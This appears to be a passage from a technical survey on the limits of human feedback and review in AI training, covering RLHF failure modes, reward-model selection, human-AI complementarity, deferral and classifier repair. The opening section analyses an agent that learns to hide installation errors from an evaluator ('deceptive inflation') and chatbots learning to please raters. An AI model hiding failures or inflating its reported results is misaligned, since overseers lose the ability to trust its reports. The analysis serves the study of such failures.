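An agent has to install drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, a software package that needs them. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the drivers and stopping there is worth 1 point, and installing both is worth 11. If the CUDA installation fails and the log shows the error, the result is worth −4. The agent can also use a command that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden this way is worth −5, because the evaluator would rather know about it. Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time.

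When the log mentions the drivers and nothing else, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Suppose she considers the two equally likely. She then values what she sees at the average of 1 and −5, which is −2. That is a low score, but it is better than the −4 she gives to a failure she can see. The agent's three main options compare as follows:

| What the agent does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
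|---|---|---|
| Installs the drivers and stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Logging errors is the best option, but RLHF will teach the agent to hide them, even though the evaluator already suspects a hidden failure half the time. Collecting more comparisons won't help, because it will only bring the reward model's estimate closer to the 4.5.

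Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for cases where an agent raises its score by making the evaluator overestimate its work. They don't assume that the agent intends to deceive anyone. Scott Emmons, a co-author, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that their definition covers behaviour an agent finds by trial and error, even if the agent has no model of what the evaluator believes.

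More suspicion would help in this example, but logging errors would become the higher-scoring option only if the evaluator believed there was more than an 83% chance of a hidden failure. Suspicion can also cause a different fault. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the drivers and stop, which is worth 1. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure, she values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation openly is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly, so training favours the attempt. The agent does worse work to prove that it is hiding nothing, which the paper calls overjustification.

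Emmons illustrates the two faults with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. He might sweep dirt under the couch, or he might keep carrying the broom through the living room, where his parents are trying to watch television, so that they see him working. According to the paper's main theorem, behaviour that scores best with the evaluator but is not truly best must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same log and that the evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to what she believes happened.

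One possible fix is to work out what the evaluator believed and interpret her feedback accordingly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) illustrates this with an early experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. If engineers had known this, they could have treated the evaluators' praise as praise for grasping.

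Even perfect knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs may not be enough to learn the true values of outcomes. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, and both kinds of success have a true value of 11. If the evaluator thinks them equally likely when she sees that log, her feedback determines only their average, so values of 1 and 21 fit it as well as the true ones. A model that happened to learn 21 for success with suppressed messages would go back to suppressing them.

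In other cases the ambiguity disappears. Lang and colleagues tested four versions of their examples on a simulated evaluator whose beliefs were available to the learning method. Ordinary RLHF found the best behaviour in none of the four, and the corrected method found it in three, though the team attributed one of those to luck. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity vanishes if the evaluator's beliefs about what she sees are varied enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use, and they have not tested their preliminary proposal to get a substitute from a large AI model. For the software agent, a simpler solution is to let the evaluator see the error messages.

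### Selecting the highest-rated answer

A reward model can be right about nearly every answer and still lead to bad results, because training favours the answers it rates highest. Suppose a chatbot drafts answers, and 1% of its drafts are bad but look perfect to the reward model. The other drafts are acceptable and score a little lower. If the chatbot sends out one draft at random, users get a bad answer 1% of the time. If it writes 100 drafts and sends the one with the top rating, users get a bad answer whenever at least one of the 100 is bad:

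1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 10 drafts the figure is about 10%, and with 500 it is over 99%. To bring it back to 1% with 100 drafts, the developers would have to reduce the share of bad drafts that look perfect from one in 100 to about one in 10,000. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary drafts is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on the drafts it selects.

The example is deliberately extreme, because no good draft is rated as highly as the bad ones. Suppose instead that another 9% of drafts deserve a perfect rating and get it. One in ten of the drafts with a perfect rating is then bad, so selection returns a bad answer about 10% of the time, and writing more drafts doesn't raise that figure. The damage from selection depends on how many good answers share the top rating with the bad ones.

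Fluri and colleagues prove a more general result in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024). If a reward model's average error is low enough, the system trained on it is guaranteed to behave well. But for any fixed level of error above zero, some realistic sets of training data still allow the system to behave badly. This is because an average gives little weight to behaviour that is rare in the data, and training can make that behaviour common. They find that the problem can persist even when developers penalise the system for moving too far from its original behaviour, a common precaution in RLHF.

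More feedback helps if people can see that the selected answers are bad. The error is then in the reward model, and selection makes it much easier to find. Raters will find about 63 bad answers in 100 selected ones, compared with about one in 100 random drafts. Developers can add those ratings to the training data and repeat the process. But if the bad answers look perfect to people too, more ratings will reinforce the reward model's mistake, and the chatbot will learn to please its raters rather than help them.

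### Categories that nobody has supplied

Feedback also depends on people recognising what they are judging. The philosopher L.A. Paul raised this point after Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, gave a talk at Yale. The forum post *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* transcribes the exchange. Christian had described an early RLHF experiment in which people watched pairs of videos of a simulated robot and chose the one that looked more like a backflip.

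Paul observed that this worked because the raters knew what a backflip was. She was more worried about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic, the internet or a president who doesn't follow the rule of law. People are bad at describing such events before they happen. Paul argued that when they do happen, they may also invalidate the judgements of better and worse that a machine has already learned.

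Christian agreed, then discussed calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Such a model could refer doubtful cases to a person. Paul replied that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is a different problem from facing something that fits none of them.

A small calculation supports her distinction. Suppose a model can diagnose only three lung diseases, A, B and C, all equally common, and is used on a patient with a fourth. The patient's symptoms occur in one in 1,000 cases of B and in one in 10,000 cases of either A or C. They match all three poorly, but Bayes' rule only compares the three with one another, so it gives B a probability of 83%. The model may have been perfectly calibrated on earlier patients, because none of them had the fourth disease.

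Developers could add a category called "something else" and give it a starting probability of 1%. They would then have to estimate how likely these symptoms are in a disease nobody has seen. An estimate of one in 100 raises the probability of "something else" to about 20%, and one in ten raises it to about 72%. The category can prompt the model to call a doctor, but how readily it does so depends on that estimate, for which there is no data.

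On the forum, one commenter did not see why Paul's point was a criticism of RLHF, since developers could use RLHF to train a model to ask questions when it is confused about people's preferences. Someone replied that the model would also have to know when to be confused. Exposing it to many extreme events in training might well make it more cautious in general, but developers can only stage events they have thought of. The software of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had no category for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

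Another comment distinguished questions that have an answer from questions that people have yet to settle. Someone choosing between two careers may have no preference for a model to discover, and might become happy in either. A model that assumes every question has a hidden right answer would make the choice for her, perhaps in a way she wouldn't approve of.

Paul's objection is strongest for the first case of a new kind. She noted that people can learn from a single example and form judgements quickly. After the first case, people can name the new category, and engineers can add it to the model. Human feedback is then very useful, unless the system had to act before anyone noticed the case was new.

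### What the proofs leave open

Some papers argue more broadly that human feedback permanently limits what AI systems can achieve. *Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) presents a theorem that any learner relying mainly on human feedback will keep some error above the minimum, however much data it receives. But one of the theorem's assumptions is that the rule that best fits the feedback is worse than the best available rule by some amount greater than zero, from which it follows that a learner that fits the feedback perfectly will be worse by at least that amount. The proof is valid, but because it assumes this gap, it can't show that any real system has one.

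Sometimes there is no gap. If raters answer yes-or-no questions and get a random 10% of them wrong, 90% of the answers to each question are still right. The rule that best fits their answers is then also the correct one, and training will find it with enough data. Rodriguez Dominguez also states a theorem specifically about RLHF, that a bias favouring some behaviour over others always leads training away from the best behaviour. This is false as stated, because raters who exaggerate how good the best answer is have this kind of bias and still choose the best answer.

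Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, gets a limit from how much information people can pass on. Suppose a person wants one of 1,024 equally likely things. Picking out the right one takes ten bits of information. If her feedback carries only four bits, Cao's formula says that a learner will choose the wrong thing at least half the time:

error ≥ 1 − (4 + 1) ÷ 10 = 50%

Cao concludes that adding labels cannot overcome this limit. That is correct if the extra labels are about other people's wishes, since they add no information about hers. But the developer could also ask her more questions, and ten reliable yes-or-no answers would supply all ten bits. In Cao's terms, this raises the capacity of the feedback, though it works only as long as she has more to tell.

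Rodriguez Dominguez allows that information from outside human judgement can reduce or remove the gap, and mentions running programs, looking things up and using other tools. A programmer may approve code that contains an error, but running the code on suitable inputs can expose it. A hospital can similarly compare a model's predictions with what happened to its patients. These checks can also miss errors, because a test covers only the inputs someone chose and a patient's record shows only the outcome of the treatment she received.

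## Theory of when a reviewer improves on the model

A reviewer who catches a model's errors also replaces some right answers with wrong ones. Review raises accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A reviewer who catches half of the 100 errors corrects 50 answers. She breaks even if she also spoils 50 of the 900 right answers, which is about 5.6% of them. If the model gets 990 right, catching half of its errors corrects only five answers, and the limit falls to five in 990, or about 0.5%. For a model with accuracy a and a reviewer who catches a share c of its errors, the general formula is

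highest tolerable rate of wrong overrides = c × (1 − a) ÷ a

The same calculation applies to a judge who overrides a risk score. The condition for improving on the model is harder to meet when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer can spot an error and still replace it with another wrong answer.

### Why better models are harder to review

As a model improves, its reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she could change to wrong ones. Suppose she works out every answer herself, gets 90% right, and errs independently of the model. If the model is right on 990 of 1,000 cases, she will disagree with it on 108 of them. The model will be wrong in nine of these cases, and she will be wrong in the other 99. If she overrides it every time they disagree, accuracy will fall from the model's 99% to her own 90%.

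A reviewer can do better by overriding the model only on strong evidence. If the model is right 99% of the time, Bayes' rule implies that her evidence should be more than 99 times as likely if the model is wrong as if it is right. For a model that is right 90% of the time, nine times is enough. Experiments fit this pattern. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that human-AI pairs tended to beat the better partner only where people alone outperformed the AI.

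### When some errors cost more

The calculation changes if some errors are worse than others. Suppose all ten errors of the 99% model are missed illnesses, and missing an illness is ten times as bad as a false alarm. Catching five of them offsets the harm of 50 false alarms. If the model correctly clears 950 healthy patients, the reviewer can wrongly flag up to 50 of them, or 5.3%, before doing more harm than good. If false alarms were ten times as bad as missed illnesses, catching five illnesses would not justify even one false alarm.

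*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) compared emergency physicians' decisions to admit or discharge 3,617 patients with bleeding in the digestive tract with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The physicians were right for about 55% of patients, while a rule that admitted everyone scoring above 7 was right for about 79%. But the physicians sent home only about 1% of the patients who needed hospital care, compared with 27% for the rule. Per 1,000 patients, the physicians missed about 109 fewer who needed care and admitted about 348 more who didn't. Their decisions were therefore better than the rule's if missing a patient is more than about 3.2 times as bad as an unneeded admission.

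However, being cautious does not require a physician. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 missed only 2% of the patients who needed care and was right for about 60% of patients overall. To improve on a well-chosen cut-off, the physicians would need to know something that the score leaves out.

### Testing whether experts add information

Alur and colleagues tested for such knowledge by pairing patients who were identical on all nine inputs to the score. Any rule that uses only those inputs must treat both patients in a pair alike. The researchers then swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. If the physicians had no information beyond the nine inputs, a swap would be as likely to improve the decisions as to make them worse.

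Most of the 1,000 swaps made no difference, because the physicians had made the same decision for both patients or both had the same outcome. Of the 44 that did, 42 made the decisions worse and two made them better, a split that chance would almost never produce. The physicians had useful information even though their decisions were less accurate than the score's. They may have asked about blood thinners, for example, which the score ignores.

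Exact pairs are rare when the input is an image. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, therefore look for groups of cases that a whole class of models cannot tell apart. In such a group, every model f in the class satisfies

|Cov(f(X), Y)| ≤ α

where X is the input, Y is the outcome and α is a small number. In words, no model's predictions rise or fall much with the outcome inside the group. If an expert's judgements do, she is adding something that no model in the class supplies. It may be information missing from the input, or a pattern in the input that the models failed to learn.

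They applied this test to eight X-ray models and three radiologists, using 500 chest X-rays to detect a collapsed lung. All eight models reported a collapse for 148 patients. Of these patients, one radiologist correctly cleared 43% of those who had no collapse and still recognised 84% of those who had one. The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so they had noticed something in them that the models missed. But the reference diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favoured human readers.

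The reported percentages correspond to 42 patients without a collapse and 106 with one, so we can work out what would happen if each radiologist overrode the models:

| Radiologist | False alarms corrected | Right answers spoiled | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 29 | −9 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The radiologists added information, but their overrides would hardly have improved accuracy. If missing a collapse is even 15% worse than a false alarm, all three would have done more harm than good.

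### Information that changes no decision

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) explains that a reviewer's knowledge is valuable only if it moves the probability of illness past the point where a different action becomes best.

Among the 148 patients, 72% had a collapse. When the first radiologist reported a collapse, the probability rose to 79%, and when she reported none, it fell to 49%. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best decision changes when the probability falls below 50%, so her "no" changes it by a margin of one percentage point. If missing a collapse is five times as bad as a false alarm, the best decision changes only below one in six, or 17%. Neither of her answers brings the probability that low, so consulting her has no value for the decision.

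Shah and colleagues paired one X-ray model with five radiologists on each of five conditions, then calculated the value of the same readings under three weightings of errors. When missed disease and false alarms counted equally, the readings that most improved the model's predictions also tended to be the most valuable for decisions, with an average correlation of 0.48. When missed disease counted five times as much as false alarms, the correlation was about zero. When false alarms counted five times as much as missed disease, the radiologist's readings had no estimated value on any image in 18 of the 25 pairings.

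### Errors that fall on different cases

A reviewer can also help without extra information if she and the model make different mistakes. *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) compared people and image classifiers on 4,800 noisy pictures. The correlation between a person's and a machine's judgements was about 0.4, compared with roughly 0.7 between two people or two machines.

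Their model measures how clearly a judge's score for the right label stands out from its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the noise. For two equally good judges with correlation ρ, the best way of combining their judgements multiplies this signal by

√(2 ÷ (1 + ρ))

At a correlation of 0.7 the gain is 8%, and at 0.4 it is 20%. Adding a person to a machine may therefore help more than adding a second machine, even if the person is somewhat less accurate. But with these correlations, the formula implies that a second machine helps more when a machine's signal is more than about 27% stronger than a person's.

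More recent models still make different errors from people on some tasks. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. The model was right on 65.3% of them. Groups of three people were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of the items, while the model was right and the groups wrong on 15.5%. Always choosing correctly between the model and the group would give 78.0% accuracy, but replacing every model answer with the group's would lower accuracy by about three points. The study selected tasks that were difficult for models, so the potential gain is probably smaller in ordinary use.

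On other tasks the errors overlap heavily. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found that the errors of people and GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.96 in forecasting events, but 0.22 in predicting the results of social science experiments. They prove that overlap matters most to someone who does not know how accurate the AI is. She can be sure of gaining from its advice if its errors tend to go in the opposite direction from hers. If they tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure only when the overlap is small relative to her own uncertainty and the minimum accuracy she can assume the AI has.

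### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

It seems natural to follow whichever of the two is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can go badly wrong even if both are perfectly calibrated. An invented group of 200 patients shows how:

| Patients | Model's estimate of illness | Doctor's estimate of illness | Truth |
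|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 80% | 80% | All ill |
| 30 | 80% | 40% | All healthy |
| 30 | 40% | 80% | All healthy |
| 20 | 40% | 40% | All ill |

The model estimates an 80% chance of illness for 150 patients, of whom 120 are ill, and a 40% chance for the other 50, of whom 20 are ill. The model and the doctor are both calibrated, and either alone would be right about 150 patients (75%). When they disagree, the 80% estimate is more confident but always points to the wrong answer, so following the more confident estimate gives the right answer for only 120 patients (60%). Averaging the two estimates gives the same accuracy.

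The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer. If a rule never does worse than the less accurate of the two in any setting, it must in effect always follow the same one, except when the other is completely certain. A hospital could therefore safely let a doctor override a model's obvious errors, provided she is always right when she says she is certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because she may be wrong more than 5% of the time in the cases where the model disagrees with her.

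The theorem doesn't rule out better rules for a particular hospital. Someone with records of both sets of estimates and the outcomes would see that patients here are always healthy when the doctor and the model disagree, and could classify all 200 correctly. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee requires either such records or independent errors, and nobody can simply assume that the two err independently.

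### Sending only some cases to a person

Learning to defer puts such records to use. The system learns from past cases when to answer by itself and when to hand a case to a person. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 developed a way to train the model and the deferral rule together. The best rule, as *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) states it, is to defer when

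P(person is right on this case) > P(model's best guess is right on this case)

Suppose a model is right on 99% of 900 routine cases and 60% of 100 difficult ones, for a total of 951 correct decisions. A doctor who is right on 85% of both kinds would get 850 right if she decided every case. If she decides only the difficult cases and the model decides the rest, the total rises to 976, and she decides a tenth as many cases.

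This depends on knowing which cases are difficult. Shi and colleagues tested 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human-AI pairings. Even with the best deferral rule for each, accuracy was on average 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. Confidence was a weak guide, since one model, Sonnet, stated higher confidence in a right answer than in a wrong one only 73% of the time. A deferral rule can also learn a fault from its training records. The pneumonia model's low risk estimates for asthmatic patients matched the recorded deaths, so a rule trained on those records would have had no basis for sending these patients to a doctor.

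A reviewer's accuracy can also change. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a system that tracks a reviewer's recent results and sends her fewer cases when her performance declines, for instance from fatigue.

*To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) points out that choosing between person and model also wastes information they could have combined. In an extreme case, a patient is in danger if exactly one of two equally common signs is present. The model sees one sign, and the doctor learns about the other by talking to the patient. Each alone can only guess, so deferral gives 50% accuracy. Entering the doctor's finding into the model would give 100%.

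### Where people still catch errors

Even the strongest current models fail some questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 easy questions, in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, they succeeded on an average of 86% of the groups.

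People working alone got 90.8% of the original questions right, so a reviewer who replaced the best models' answers with her own would lower their scores. But people and models struggled with different tasks. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, but found it easy to count objects and read text in images, which were among the models' weakest tasks. Visual mistakes accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, so a reviewer with limited time would do better to check answers about images than to recheck the logic.

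Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused at least one model to fail and that at least three of four people had solved in the original version, so these figures do not show how often models fail in everyday use.

Asking a model again may not expose its mistakes. If the best model's errors had been random, it would have answered correctly all 16 times in about 70% of the groups. It did so in 92%, because it tended to fail the same questions every time. Different models often failed the same questions too. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models got the same variant wrong, so a second model would have been a poor check on the first.

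## Experiments in correcting image and diagnostic classifiers

A classifier is a learned system that sorts inputs into categories, such as healthy and diseased leaves. Researchers have tried to repair faulty classifiers by adding labels, noting which features to ignore, correcting intermediate judgements, or refitting only the last stage of a network. They usually planted the fault or chose one they already knew about. In most of these experiments, software gave the feedback in place of a person, by looking up the right answers in the data set.

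### More labels

*Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods of active learning, which is meant to save labels by choosing the most informative cases, on a task where a model answers questions about pictures. No method reliably beat choosing questions at random, and some did worse. The experiments used five models and four sets of questions, the largest with 900,000. Each run began with answers to between 5% and 50% of the questions. A method then chose another batch, software revealed the answers, and the researchers retrained the model and repeated the process.

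To find out why, the team trained a model on all the questions and tracked its confidence in the right answers. For 25–30% of the questions, confidence stayed low however often the model saw the answer. Some of these required reading text in the picture ("What is the first word on the black car?"), which the models could not do. Others required outside knowledge or had several right answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The active learning methods chose these questions because the model was uncertain about them. Training on the answers didn't reduce that uncertainty, so the methods kept choosing similar questions.

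After the team removed half of the questions, mostly the unlearnable ones, active learning needed only a half to a third as many labels as random selection. But the team identified those questions by training a model on answers to the whole set, so this approach wouldn't reduce the number of labels a developer has to collect.

*Smart Cuts* (2025) tries a more practical version for detecting code with security flaws. It identifies 207 hard-to-learn examples in a first round of training, then uses similarity to them to guide later choices of examples. This method generally beat both random choice and standard active learning. Standard active learning also beat random choice on this task, so its failure with pictures is not universal.

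More labels fix the first of the six faults, a lack of data, as long as the model can learn from them. A model that can't read text needs a new capability, and someone has to rewrite the question about the shelf.

### Telling a model what to ignore

A classifier can learn a shortcut even when all the labels are correct. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a small grey square to a corner of each image in a standard set of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network was right on 99.6% of the training images but only 55% of the test images, compared with 96% of the test images when there were no squares.

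Their remedy lets a person mark the pixels that should not matter. Training then looks for the network weights that make this total as small as possible:

loss = Σ −log(p) + λ₁ Σ (A × s)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

1. In the first term, p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. This is the ordinary penalty for wrong answers, and it is zero when p is 100%.
2. In the second term, s measures how strongly the network's output (strictly, the sum of its log-probabilities) responds to a small change in one pixel. A is 1 if the person marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not, so unmarked pixels drop out. Squaring makes increases and decreases count alike. The number λ₁ sets how much the reasons matter compared with the answers.
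3. The third term keeps the weights θ small, which is a common precaution and has nothing to do with the shortcut.

Suppose one network uses the grey square and gives the right digit a probability of 99%. Its first term is 0.01. If its squared responses to the marked pixels add up to 0.0004 and λ₁ is 1,000, its second term is 0.4, for a total of 0.41. Another network ignores the square and gives the right digit 90%. Its first term is 0.11 and its second is zero, so training prefers it even though it fits the labels less well. (The numbers are invented, except λ₁, and leave out the third term.)

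With the squares marked, test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary digits. Choosing λ₁ was difficult, however. Engineers normally pick such settings by checking accuracy on data held back from training, but these data could contain the same shortcut, so a network that used it would still score well. Ross and colleagues recommended raising λ₁ until the first two terms were about equal. If λ₁ is far too high, the network does no better than guessing.

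Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied a version of this penalty to a fault that nobody had planted. Their networks examined discs cut from sugar beet leaves to predict which plants had a fungal disease. One network used hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than a colour photograph, and was right 99% of the time. The researchers found this suspicious because the task is hard and many infected leaves had no visible spots. Maps of the influential pixels showed that the network identified infected samples by the nutrient gel under the leaf.

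A plant biologist decided that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction, so the team penalised the network for using it. Accuracy fell to 95%, but the network now based its predictions on the leaf, and often on the disease spots. The team had no test images without the fault, so they replaced the background of the existing ones with an average colour. With one choice of average, the original network scored 50%, the level of chance, and the corrected one scored 82%.

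The same penalty failed on a network that used ordinary colour photographs, which kept relying on the background to some extent whatever settings the researchers tried. This is probably because the hyperspectral network had relied mainly on wavelengths that colour photographs don't record. Penalising a shortcut can work only if the inputs contain something better for the model to use.

Schramowski and colleagues also tested a method that needs no penalty. Software makes copies of each image with the marked part randomized and the label unchanged, so the marked part no longer predicts the label. On pictures of clothing with a planted shortcut, one copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Three copies raised it to 85%, the same accuracy as with the penalty.

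Both methods repair shortcuts that a person can point to. They would be less useful for the asthma rule, because related features could take over if the asthma feature were penalised, just as they could if it were deleted.

### Correcting an intermediate judgement

A doctor may find it easier to see that an X-ray shows no bone spur than to say what is wrong with a final prediction. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) built networks that let people correct the features behind a prediction. Their model for knee X-rays first predicts ten features that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and then calculates the severity of arthritis from those features alone. If a doctor changes "bone spur present" to "absent", the model recalculates the severity.

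On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the model's typical error was just over 0.4. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced it to about 0.3. Software, rather than a doctor, made the corrections by copying in values that radiologists had already recorded, so every correction was assumed to be right.

Corrections can also increase a model's error. The researchers trained one version mainly to get the final grade right, with little pressure to get the concepts right. Its error rose slightly when they corrected its concepts, because the number labelled "bone spur" no longer matched what a radiologist means by the term. *Chat-CBM* (2025) describes a related problem called leakage, in which a concept's score carries extra information about the answer. Replacing the score with a plain yes or no removes that information, which made corrections less effective on one of the paper's data sets.

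Recent results with simulated corrections may overstate how much a person's corrections would help. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the model classifies an image from a written caption, and adding one concept to the caption raises accuracy by 12 to 14 points on the categories it most often gets wrong. The software chose that concept by looking up the correct category, whereas a person who needed the model's help would not know which concept to add.

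Experiments with real people have found smaller effects. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, asked 12 clinicians with expertise in dermatology to diagnose ten skin images each, with a model that was right on seven. Seven of the clinicians changed at least one concept, making 93 changes in total, of which 14 altered the model's diagnosis. In this study and another with 104 people playing blackjack, participants' decisions matched the model's more often, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. With only 12 clinicians, the dermatology study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

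In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran larger studies, with 705 people in total. In the first, people judged whether emails were fraudulent, assisted by a model that was right on 80% of them. The model used concepts such as "time pressure" and "reply request".

| Help from the model | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 76% |
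| Its answer only | 81% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could change | 83% |

The small differences between the three kinds of help could be due to chance. But on emails the model got wrong, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its answer. Being able to change the concepts did not measurably improve overall accuracy.

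The second study used photographs of two sparrow species. The task was unfamiliar, and its concepts, such as a striped chest, were easier to check. From both studies, Bogani and colleagues conclude that changing concepts helps when people find the task hard, can identify the concepts easily and use the tool. The condition about tool use is hard to interpret because participants chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more careful anyway. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) points out that the benefit also depends on which concepts and cases people check.

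Changing a concept is a form of review, so it repairs none of the six faults unless someone uses the corrections for retraining. But designing the model around concepts can make it rely less on a shortcut, even without corrections. Koh and colleagues trained networks on images of birds in which the background gave away the species, then tested them with the backgrounds shuffled. An ordinary network got 63% of the test images wrong, while the concept models got 48% to 50% wrong. Each concept appeared in many species, and so against many backgrounds, which made the background a poor predictor of the concept.

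### Refitting the last layer

A neural network that classifies images first turns the picture into a list of features, and its last layer then takes a weighted sum of them. A network that relies on a shortcut may have failed to learn the right features, or it may have learned them but given them too little weight. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) found that the second was often true.

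One test used pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. The background matched the bird in 95% of the 4,795 training images. A network trained on them was right 98% of the time on average, but only 75% on its worst combination of bird and background.

The researchers also trained a network on images where the background always matched the kind of bird. Its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38%. But when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey, it correctly classified at least 94% of each kind of bird. The network had learned what the birds looked like, even though it could have relied on the background alone in training.

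To use those features, Kirichenko and colleagues kept the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer on a small set of images in which all four combinations were equally common. In that set the background says nothing about the bird, so the new layer gives it less weight. The calculation is ordinary logistic regression. They did the same for a network that predicted hair colour from photographs of celebrities, where only 1% of the training images showed blond men:

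| Task | Accuracy on worst group, before → after | Average accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Hair colour | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |

Average accuracy fell because these averages give most weight to the common combinations, where the shortcut works. A developer who looked only at the average would have rejected both repairs.

Sometimes the network has not learned the right features. In one test, each image had a handwritten digit above a picture of a car or truck, and the digit always matched the correct label. The digit was so much simpler to learn that refitting could not recover good features for the vehicle. Refitting also had a limited effect on image networks' tendency to rely on texture more than shape. It raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while training a whole network on images with altered textures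 raised it to 81%.

Refitting therefore repairs a shortcut when the network already has better features. It is a reweighting, the shallowest kind of change. It takes little computation, but someone has to know what the shortcut is and find enough cases where it fails.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations of a model's predictions can reveal a shortcut to someone who isn't looking for it. They used three planted shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if, when they added the shortcut to other images, the model moved more than 85% of them into the category associated with that shortcut.

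They then showed 200 people a classifier of dog breeds and asked how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned one group about possible shortcuts and said nothing to the other. The median ratings were:

| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
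|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Influential pixels | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, two of the explanations made people somewhat less keen on the faulty model, but the median rating never fell below the middle of the scale. People clearly rejected the model only when they had a warning and could see how much it relied on named concepts, including the shortcut. A warning without an explanation did not help.

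In separate tests on X-rays, pixel-highlighting methods could show that a model relied on the tag if someone gave them an image containing it. But they also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, its method compares explanations from models with and without the shortcut, and developers who do not know about a shortcut usually have no model without it.

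The sugar beet researchers did find a shortcut they had not known about. It probably helped that they were already suspicious of the 99% accuracy, and that the gel was a large, visible area that a biologist could dismiss at once.

Ross and colleagues offered another way to search. Software trains a network, marks whatever it relied on most as irrelevant, trains another, and repeats the process. An expert then chooses among the networks, which rely on different features. On the digits with grey squares, the second network already avoided the squares. The expert doesn't have to guess the shortcut in advance, but must still recognise which network relies on appropriate features.

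### Planted shortcuts and real ones

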